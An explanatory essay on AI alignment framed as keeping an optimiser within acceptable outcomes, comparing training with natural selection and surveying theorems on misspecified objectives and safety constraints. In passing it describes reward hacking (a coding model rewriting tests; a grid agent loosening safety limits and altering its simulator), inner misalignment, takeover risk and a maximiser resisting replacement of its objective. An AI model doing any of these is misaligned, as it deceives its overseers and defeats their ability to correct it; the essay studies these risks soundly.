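# AI alignment as keeping an optimiser within acceptable outcomes, and the comparison with natural selection

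## The framing and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people want, or at least in ways people can live with. One framing treats a capable AI system as an optimiser, meaning a process or system that makes outcomes scoring high on some measure more likely than they would otherwise be. A very powerful optimiser can change the world a great deal, and most of the outcomes it could produce would be bad for people. Alignment is then the task of keeping the optimiser within the small set of outcomes that people can accept.

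Writers who put the problem this way often compare it with natural selection. Nobody set limits on what selection could produce. Over billions of years it spread life into almost every habitat on Earth and produced human beings, who do not pursue reproduction above all else. People use the comparison to argue for at least three different things, and how relevant that history is to AI depends on which one they are arguing for.

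### Optimisers and the measurement of their power

A route planner is an optimiser. The driver enters a destination, and the program searches possible routes for the one with the lowest travel time. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) places route-finding in combinatorial search, perhaps the oldest established area of AI, in which a program considers many possible sequences of actions and looks for a good one. A driver with a planner usually takes the fastest route, which a driver turning at random would almost never do.

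Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to put a number on this. In *Optimization* (2008), he ranks all possible outcomes by how well they serve the optimiser's goal, counts those at least as good as the one that came about, and divides by the total. The smaller the share, the more powerful the optimiser. Because the shares soon become tiny, he takes a logarithm:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

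Suppose a city offers 1,024 routes between two addresses and the planner returns the fastest. Only one route in 1,024 is that good, and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, so the planner has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If it had returned the fourth fastest, 4 routes in 1,024, or 1 in 256, would be at least that good, which is 8 bits. A route from the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit. Each further bit halves the share of routes that are at least as good, so 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

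The calculation needs a ranking and a list of outcomes, and the list is the weaker part. If enough routes with pointless detours are added to bring the total to 1,048,576, the same planner returning the same route now scores 20 bits. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up of October 2008, objected that many real search spaces have no natural boundary. Yudkowsky had already granted in the post that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate. That seems right, because "bits" is an exact measure in a toy city but only a figure of speech in almost every other case.

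The measure also ignores the resources used. A program that checks every route one by one scores the same 10 bits as one that finds the answer in a millisecond. Yudkowsky therefore separates optimisation power from intelligence, which he takes to be optimisation power relative to the resources used. By that definition, natural selection is powerful but unintelligent by human standards, since it used a planet's worth of material and billions of years.

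Another reader's objection matters more for alignment. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin doesn't come up heads on its next flip. About half of all outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can exert at most about one bit of optimisation. It would still score one bit if it vaporised the coin and then enclosed a star in solar collectors to power endless checks that the coin was gone. Bits measure how narrow a target is on the optimiser's own scale, but they don't measure how much else changes on the way. People who worry about a "powerful optimiser" usually mean one that can hit narrow targets and can also rearrange a great deal of the world in doing so.

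*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) starts from a different property, robustness. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A heated room with a thermostat qualifies because the temperature climbs back after someone opens a window and it drops. A billiard table doesn't, since nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. The definition is useful for thinking about human attempts to correct an AI, because a system that returns to its target after every disturbance will also return to it after a correction, unless the correction changes the target.

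One objection to both definitions, which the essay *Defining optimization* lists among its hard cases, is that any outcome can be called the "target" of the process that led to it. Yudkowsky replies that describing a process by its goal must help us predict something. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than which moves it will make, so describing it by its goal is useful. Saying that a coin which always lands heads "aims at" heads doesn't help us predict anything more.

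### The acceptable region

The acceptable region is the set of outcomes that the people affected could tolerate. It is much larger than the set they would choose. It may include futures that are strange, poorer than one might hope, or unfair in ways later generations could correct, but it excludes human extinction.

*Optimization* opens with a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins that there are "vastly more ways of being dead" than of being alive. Similarly, the essay says, only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a car. People would likewise survive and do well in only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of the world. The present world is one of those arrangements, so an optimiser too weak to change much leaves people roughly where they are, whatever its goal. A very powerful optimiser could move the world to an arrangement in which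 people don't survive or do well.

The region's small size does not by itself show that an AI will miss it, since nobody expects an AI to pick a future at random. Car makers hit the tiny target of a working car millions of times a year. The result depends on whether the optimiser's own target lies inside the region. A written objective such as travel time in minutes is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people really want and correlates with it only under some conditions. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. A planner scored on minutes alone will send lorries past a school to save ten seconds. A rule that closes the school street to lorries is a constraint, a condition that must hold however much breaking it would improve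 the score.

The framing depends on the claim that a flaw in the objective that does little harm in a weak optimiser can lead a strong one to outcomes outside the acceptable region. The premise most open to dispute is that such flaws will survive development, because AI companies have a great deal of influence over what their systems pursue and can test and correct them.

Alan Turing said in 1951, before these terms were in use, that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for the system he hoped someone would build. He wrote about the subject for an academic volume on global catastrophes in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), and in *Value is Fragile* (2009) he argued that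 a future missing even one dimension of human value could be worth almost nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is true, nobody can rely on an AI's abilities alone to bring it into the acceptable region.

### Other meanings of "alignment"

The picture of an optimiser leaving the acceptable region belongs to "takeover avoidance", one of three ideals called alignment that Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish in *Position*. Under this ideal, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and the fear is of future systems too capable for people to stop. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this tradition, around 2016, but much of the research published under that name has other aims. Under "task reliability", an AI is aligned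 if it does what its users or developers want. OpenAI used the word this way when it described language models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users. Under "social judiciousness", a system fails if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends such as polarisation or discrimination.

The ideals can conflict. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers intended succeeds at task reliability but may fail at social judiciousness. Training a language model to make fewer false statements reduces misinformation but also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not welcome without other safeguards. Jha and colleagues also distinguish giving a system the properties people want from ruling out the ones they don't. Ruling out unwanted properties is usually harder to check, because a developer can score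 performance on a fixed task but cannot list every way of going wrong. Keeping an optimiser within an acceptable region is a task of this kind. It is also a more modest aim than matching human values, since a system can fall well short of what people most want without doing anything they find unacceptable.

The framing leaves open whose acceptance counts. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour from the main archive of language-technology research. Their annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, and the most common label was "underspecified". The papers also often did not specify which population's judgements they meant. Whose acceptance counts hardly matters for extinction, but it matters a good deal for an outcome such as a lasting concentration of power, which some people would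 accept and others would not.

Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who set the danger aside must do so because they find it implausible. The disagreement is therefore largely about facts, and those facts concern systems more capable than any yet built. Natural selection is an appealing comparison because it is a powerful optimiser that has already run for a very long time and left a record.

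### Natural selection and the training of AI models

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and the inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Small advantages compound over generations. If 10 animals in a population of 1,000 carry a variant that gives them 10 per cent more surviving offspring than the rest, then, ignoring chance, carriers make up half the population after about 48 generations and more than 99 per cent after 100.

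Fitness is biologists' term for success in leaving copies. The version that matters most in arguments about AI is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives who carry the same genes. A worker bee that never breeds can still have high inclusive fitness if it helps its mother raise sisters. Calling selection an optimiser of fitness is a simplification. Nature has no written objective, and selection can go in circles without optimising anything because, as *Optimization* notes, one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

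Developers of AI models start from a written objective and mostly use gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts all of a model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces error. Flint gives an example with a single number. To find the square root of two, let the error be (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the root, and start with a guess of 1. The slope of the error at 1 is −4, so increasing x slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.001, the guess moves to 1.004, and the program repeats the calculation until the guess settles near 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the next steps bring it back down. A language model has billions of such numbers, and in the first stage of training the error is how badly it predicts the next word of a text.

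Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, a scoring process gives each a reward, and the training method makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can learn to earn high rewards without doing it. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests so that its faulty program passes.

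Training can also go wrong when the measure is sound. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. The agent scores the same whether it has learned to reach doors or to reach red things, so its developers cannot tell from the scores which goal it has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may skilfully head for the red objects. This is inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues something other than the objective its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues contrast it with the outer problem, a gap between that objective and what the developers wanted.

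"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "optimiser" more strictly, for a system that searches internally through options and scores them against an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser in this sense, and neither is a thermostat, because neither one searches. A trained model may or may not be an optimiser, and its behaviour alone can't settle the question because the definition concerns internal structure.

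### Three uses of the comparison

The expansion argument compares the AI to natural selection itself. With nobody limiting it, selection spread life into nearly every niche (the conditions and resources under which a population can persist), often through adaptive radiation, in which one lineage rapidly splits into many that use different niches. By analogy, an AI that nobody limits would spread too. "Nobody limiting it" has to mean that no one set bounds on the results, since cold, hunger and distance always limited selection. The argument also needs a further step from spreading to harm, because an optimiser could spread everywhere and still leave people a life they could accept.

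In the training argument, the AI corresponds to human beings. Selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who care about friendship, music and food, and who sometimes choose to have no children. Training an AI towards an objective might likewise produce a system that pursues something else. Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison to explain inner misalignment, but warn that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They call it an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", which would show that an outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Later writers have relied more heavily on the comparison, including Nate Soares, who predicted a "sharp left turn" at which an AI's abilities would extend to new situations but its good behaviour would not, and Yudkowsky and Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Writers also differ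 on what corresponds to selection. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to gradient descent, whereas *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay that disputes the usual conclusion, compares it to the whole technology economy and the AI research industry.

The remaining use of the comparison is almost literal. AI systems vary, developers copy and modify the successful ones, and some leave many more copies and descendants than others. If the differences between systems carry over from one version to the next, selection acts on AI systems and could favour traits that help them persist and spread, whether or not anyone wants those traits. For now this looks more like selective breeding, in which people choose which organisms reproduce and in what surroundings. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* is about a later stage, "fully autonomous" AI that could sustain itself and keep producing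 new code without humans.

Evidence about one of these arguments often has no bearing on the others. If gradient descent turns out to work quite unlike selection, the training argument is weaker, but the expansion argument and the case for selection among AI systems are unaffected. A single fact can also support opposing conclusions. The growth of the human population to more than eight billion is a striking example of expansion. *Evolution Solved Alignment* measures success by the number of gene copies, so on its account the same growth is a reason to think that humans do much of what they were selected to do.

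## Mathematical results on how strong optimisation leaves the acceptable region

The claim that a small flaw in an objective becomes disastrous under strong optimisation was first argued from examples. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that share nearly all of human morality but lack one part of it. A mind without boredom finds the best experience available and replays it forever. A mind that values pleasant feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that gives no weight to conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is left to enjoy them.

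His claim is narrower than many people assume. He argues that more than one such loss would be enough by itself to destroy all the value in the future, but allows that other losses would not. He doesn't prove this, and refers readers to about three-quarters of his earlier posts for the defence. All his examples involve an objective that leaves something out. Russell warns about the same kind of objective, saying that optimisers "often" push the omitted variables to extremes. The mathematical work tries to identify the conditions under which this happens.

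Goodhart's law is the related idea in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that counts publications as a proxy for successful research. At first the research improves. Then staff start sending journals many variations on the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

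Goodhart's law does not specify how much harm follows from optimising a proxy. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues asked whether any proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the score on it can never lower the score on the true objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that essentially no unhackable pairs of proxy and true objective exist in the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. This does not show that the loss is large, since optimising a hackable proxy might lose one per cent of the value or all of it. Connecting proxies with catastrophe requires results about the size of the loss.

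### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A designer writes an objective that includes only some of the attributes. A machine then moves the world step by step through the possible states towards the highest score on that objective.

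Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Users' attention and the space on the screen are finite, which the model expresses as a limit on the sum of squares:

true value = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the objective is their sum, A + B. Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, and that nothing can fall below zero. True value is 16. The squares add up to 80, which leaves some slack, and using it to increase revenue and engagement raises true value to about 19.5 without reducing anything else. The system then starts giving up diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement. At first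 this still raises true value, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective is only 10 at that point, and it can still rise to about 14.1 if diversity and well-being fall to zero. True value would then also be about 14.1, below the initial 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises the last step by showing that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on something in the objective and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

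That doesn't make the final state bad, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives two conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. The main condition is compactness, which requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and that resources permit is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Strongly diminishing returns on every attribute are roughly enough to ensure compactness. The other condition is that some attribute omitted from the objective can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the designer cannot prevent this loss of value by choosing better attributes for the objective or a different algorithm.

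Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose people value happiness plus beauty, the objective counts only happiness, and neither can go below zero. In Neth's example, the machine ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 units of each, true value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, true value has risen from 4 to 4.25, because beauty couldn't fall far enough to cause net harm. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to establish that people end up worse off. It is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a machine could clearly do great damage in such a world.

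Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance in its place. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. An advantage of the condition is that one can judge it case by case. An objective for running a city that omits breathable air clearly satisfies it. An objective that omits the number of statues probably doesn't, since enough of other good things could make up for having none. Neth notes that the result describes only where the process ends, not how soon the decline begins.

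The model also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. In a reply to the essay *On the fragility of values*, a reader observes that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. Good things can be by-products too. If revenue comes mainly from satisfied customers, a system that maximises revenue has a reason to keep them satisfied, even though its objective does not include satisfaction. A sufficiently capable system might lose that reason by finding a way to get the revenue without satisfying customers.

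### Objectives that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

The model's proxies all ignore some attributes completely, and Neth calls these subset proxies. A designer might instead include every attribute but weight them wrongly, for instance by giving two attributes equal weight when one matters much more. Cross and colleagues analyse objectives of this sort, which rise with every attribute that people value and differ from human values only in how they trade one attribute against another.

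A strong optimiser whose objective increases with every attribute ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. This guarantee is useful because it rules out pure waste. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, every point on the frontier is the optimum of some objective of this kind. The worst case is therefore the frontier point that people value least. They describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and has learned to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objective that increases with both is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and gives up satisfaction entirely.

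How much people lose when a system has the wrong weights depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value 2a + b and the system maximises a + 2b. If the possible states fill a quarter-circle of radius 5, the best outcome for people is worth about 11.2 and the system's choice gives them about 8.9, a loss of one fifth. If the frontier is the straight line a + b = 5, the system picks the end where a = 0, and people get 5 when they could have had 10. Neither loss is close to the dead universe Yudkowsky describes. Cross and colleagues accept that wrong weights lead to the worst possible state only if the feasible region has an unusual shape. If every point on the frontier is acceptable to people, wrong weights don't take the system outside the acceptable region.

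*On the fragility of values* takes the similarly moderate view that values are fairly robust once they have been specified in full, but that specifying them is fragile. This is a fair summary of the mathematics so far, except that an objective can also go wrong by including too much.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose objective gives by far the largest reward, M, for reaching the right goal. After reaching it, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The objective also gives a small reward for a useful intermediate state, and an agent that stays there averages M/20 per step. If a round trip to the goal takes 100 steps, going for the goal averages only about M/100. The better the agent is at maximising its average reward, the more reliably it stops at the intermediate state and never reaches the goal. This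 happens even though the objective omits nothing and ranks the two rewards correctly.

### A single wrongly valued outcome

In their other results, Cross and colleagues assign each state of the world a single value instead of using attributes. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a starting probability for each state, a value function and an amount of power k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k increases, the expected value never falls, and as k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states with values at or near the top of the function's range. Here k is an adjustable parameter, not a count of bits in Yudkowsky's sense.

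By their definition, an agent's value function is catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as power grows, for any starting probabilities and any optimiser. It is partially catastrophic if human value falls to some chosen level or below. The definition is hard to satisfy because it covers every optimiser, and many functions that would do serious harm do not meet it.

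In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, and values run from 0 for the worst imaginable to 1 for the best. Developers train the agent until it disagrees with human values on at most a given fraction of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, one error can be enough for catastrophe. In the proof, the agent assigns 1 to the state people like least and agrees with people on the rest. No other state scores as high, so every optimiser ends up there.

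The example in the paper is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which an AI system controls. People value the four configurations as follows: 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one train turns and loses time, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent agrees about the first three and assigns 1 to the crash. A Boltzmann optimiser, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k × the agent's value of x) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all four configurations start out equally likely, the formula gives these results:

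| Power k | Probability of a crash | Expected true value | Expected true value if the agent's values were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

True value falls from the start because the flaw covers a quarter of this small world. In a larger world, the same flaw is harder to notice. In one example, a junction has ten switches and so 1,024 configurations. Of these, 341 have a true value of 0.9, 341 have 0.7, 341 have 0.4, and one is a crash that the agent values at 1. Expected true value starts at 0.67, rises to 0.87 at a power of 10 and is about 0.88 at 20. It then falls to 0.63 at 50 and about 0.01 at 100. Engineers who tested the system only up to a power of 20 would have seen it improve at nearly every step.

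An agent also needs more optimisation power to ruin the larger world. By Yudkowsky's measure, an agent certain to produce its favourite configuration exerts 2 bits of optimisation in the first world and 10 bits in the second. Rarer flaws take more power to find, so Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit power, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions.

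The result is milder if people regard some states as perfect. A function is then catastrophic only if the agent undervalues every perfect state and overvalues the worst one. With 100 perfect states among 1,024, that takes at least 101 errors, so developers who kept disagreement below about 9.8 per cent would rule out a catastrophic function. A single error can still do some harm, because it can make the worst state tie with the perfect ones. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with every state equally likely would then end in the worst state one time in 101.

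It follows, though Cross and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, that if developers gave every outcome in the acceptable region the same top score, the agent would have to be wrong about the whole region before its values were fully catastrophic. However, such an agent would have no reason to prefer a good acceptable future to a mediocre one.

In the continuous version, a state is a point in a space with any number of dimensions, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Developers sample states at random and require that the agent's values rarely differ from people's by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can always pass this test, however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted disagreements. They start with human values and add a spike at the worst state, so thin that random samples almost never land on it,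 but a strong optimiser goes straight to its peak.

If the agent's values were guaranteed to be within 0.05 of people's in every state, its favourite state would be at most 0.1 worse for people than the best one, since the agent could overrate its own choice by 0.05 and underrate the best state by another 0.05. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, Winter Cross agrees that such a condition excludes the worst functions but doubts that anyone could enforce it. Testing covers only a sample of states, and the state an optimiser values most may not be in it.

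None of these theorems gives the probability that training would produce a catastrophic function. Cross and colleagues say that they have shown only that such functions exist, and that the function with the spike is not a natural one. One could try to estimate the probability by assuming that training favours simple functions, for which there is some evidence. But simplicity has to be measured relative to a reference computer, and according to the informal account, the choice of computer can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes. The mathematics gives no reason to think that training selects such functions. It is more realistic to worry about errors that have a cause, such as a gap in the training data. Railway data contain few crashes, so an agent that learned from them would have the least evidence about crashes, the states that matter most.

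### How much a designer would have to specify

If errors come from too little evidence, developers could supply more. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to work out how much would be enough. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not how the agent brought it about. Training a model to imitate people is not consequentialist in this sense, because it scores the actions themselves. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but the agent may choose a method the designer would never have permitted.

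Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, contemporary value, is the best that people could expect from an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or human wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there while life goes on around it. The second, primordial value, is what people could expect from an agent that understands its surroundings very well and maximises an objective that carries no information about human wishes. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get images that score highly. They concentrate on settings where primordial value is far below contemporary value, and they count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

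On this definition, incompetence is mostly harmless. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent acts at random, its changes will rarely pass review. Suppose instead that it is very capable and its objective rewards fewer power cuts and more passed safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the new code still passes. There are fewer power cuts, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The operator could forbid that trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such tricks beforehand.

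Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits about human preferences that a safe objective has to contain:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × (divergence between the safety threshold and the primordial level)

The divergence is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about whichever outcome is most likely to be possible. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. An objective that identifies only one safe outcome is no help if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

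The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that the designer wants a 99 per cent chance of a safe one, and that each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The divergence is about 9.8 bits, so the objective needs at least 9.8 billion bits, or roughly 1.2 gigabytes. That is a lot of human feedback, but not an astronomical amount of data. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent, meaning its whole future record of requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions. Their conclusion therefore requires safe outcomes to be unimaginably rarer than one in 1,000.

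The result also depends on how far an agent can generalise. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but someone who objects to a blackout on Tuesday will object to one on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same value. They argue that clustering hardly helps because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the formula uses the most attainable cluster, and a cluster can be broad. If "the grid runs much as it did last year" were one cluster, and an agent could achieve it in nine cases out of ten, the minimum in the example above would drop from 9.8 billion bits to about 11. Eleven bits might well be too few in practice, but the theorem would no longer give any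 reason to think the task impossible.

### Limited power and objectives that change

All these results assume a fixed objective and an optimiser of great or unlimited power. Marklund and colleagues also examine what happens when the second assumption is relaxed, and prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the behaviour of an uninformed agent, which is useless but benign, and penalise the agent for moving away from it, so that it moves only as far as the gain in its objective justifies. However few bits of information about human wishes the designer can provide, some combination of objective and optimisation pressure does better than the uninformed agent. The only requirement is that some of the default behaviours have a chance of being better than others.

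Developers already do something similar, often penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, or stopping the training early. The theorem supports the general approach but doesn't specify where to set the limit. In the ten-switch railway, the right power was around 20 and a power of 100 was ruinous, but the agent's own score would have kept rising throughout. Keeping an agent close to familiar behaviour also makes it less likely to find the cure for cancer that made outcome-based objectives attractive.

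Present-day systems may also differ from the models because developers typically train a system for a limited time and then release it with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising an outcome when people use it, but it might still behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open when systems with fixed parameters are safe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax the other assumption, that the objective is fixed. They first consider a machine that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, revenue and engagement could rise to about 3.7 each, and true value would stop at about 19.5. It would never fall, because any gain in the objective would also be a gain in true value. However, it is hard to make a machine leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

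The designer can also replace the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the designer works out how much true value a little more of each attribute would add for the resources it uses, and puts the attributes that add the most for their resources into the objective. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement, at 2 units each. When all four attributes reach 5, the figures are equal and true value is at its maximum, so the process should stop. The guarantee requires that the machine doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people can respond. Without the first requirement, the machine could destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

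Neth points out that this requires the knowledge people lacked when they resorted to a proxy. A designer who could measure every attribute, and how much each contributes to true value, could write down the true objective. Neth more modestly suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and then looking for a better proxy. That requires knowing only whether life is getting better or worse, though even this is hard to judge when harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes. In the grid example, loosening the safety limits would look like an improvement until the blackout.

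Both versions require the machine to accept the change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list this as a condition of their guarantee, but a maximiser does not automatically satisfy it. If people replace its objective, the future will usually score lower on the old one, so an agent that maximises the old objective has a reason to prevent the replacement.

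## Methods for keeping an optimiser inside limits, and what they guarantee

Engineers who might not be able to change a system's objective later can try to limit the system from the start. Mathematicians and control engineers have developed several ways to do this, most with proofs. Each proof depends on an assumption, and most of the disagreement over these methods is about whether that assumption would hold for a powerful AI.

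### Constraints and penalties

One way to keep the route planner's lorries away from the school is to add a penalty of 5 minutes to the score of every route that passes it. The planner will then choose a detour that adds 3 minutes, but will send the lorry past the school if the detour adds 8, so the penalty discourages breaking the rule without preventing it. Alternatively, the operator can delete the school street from the planner's map, which makes the rule a true constraint.

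Constrained optimisation is the general form of the second approach. The usual version in reinforcement learning gives each action a cost as well as a reward and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit set by the designer. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that programs typically solve this problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty. They maximise reward − λ × (cost − d), but they also adjust the weight λ, raising it while the cost is over the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare.

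Suppose passing the school saves 10 minutes on every trip, and the limit is an average of one pass in 20 trips. With a fixed penalty, the planner passes the school every time if the penalty is below 10 minutes and never if it is above 10. The adjustable weight settles at 10, where the planner has no preference between the routes and can just meet the limit by passing the school on one trip in 20.

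This guarantee covers only the average. Since each pass saves time, the planner will use its whole allowance. An average limit may be tolerable for noise or exhaust fumes, but it offers little reassurance when a single failure is irreversible. Rao and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that learn the task and the limit together. They say that methods with strict guarantees usually need advance knowledge of what is safe.

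A penalty can replace a constraint if it is larger than anything the system could gain by breaking the rule. In this example, any penalty over 10 minutes keeps every lorry away from the school. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) builds on a general proof that, if rewards are bounded, some finite penalty for failure is large enough that a policy which is best under the penalty is also best under the constraint. The designer therefore needs to know how much the system could gain by breaking the rule.

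### The viability kernel

A rule that forbids only the failure can take effect too late to prevent it. Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall and its brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance in metres is its speed squared, divided by 16, so at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres away, it hasn't yet broken a rule against hitting the wall, but even with full braking it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 metres per second.

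The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely. For the car, it contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop. Massiani and colleagues call the states outside it unviable, because they lead to failure in finite time whatever the system does. To guarantee that the car avoids the wall, a controller must keep it inside the kernel, so at 20 metres per second the car must start braking at least 25 metres away.

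Rao and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system must be able to avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. If rain might halve the car's braking power, the required distance at 20 metres per second rises to 50 metres. Guarding against more disturbances shrinks the kernel and may leave no safe states.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes how a program can find the kernel by elimination when the number of states is finite. The program starts with all the states that aren't failures, removes any state from which no action is sure to lead to another state still in the set, and repeats this until no more can be removed. Imagine the car on a board, heading for a wall, where the driver can change speed by at most one each turn and the car then moves that many squares. At speed 4, the car needs 6 squares to stop, because it moves 3, then 2, then 1 as the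 driver brakes. If only 5 squares are left, it hits the wall on the third turn, and the program removes that starting state in its third round.

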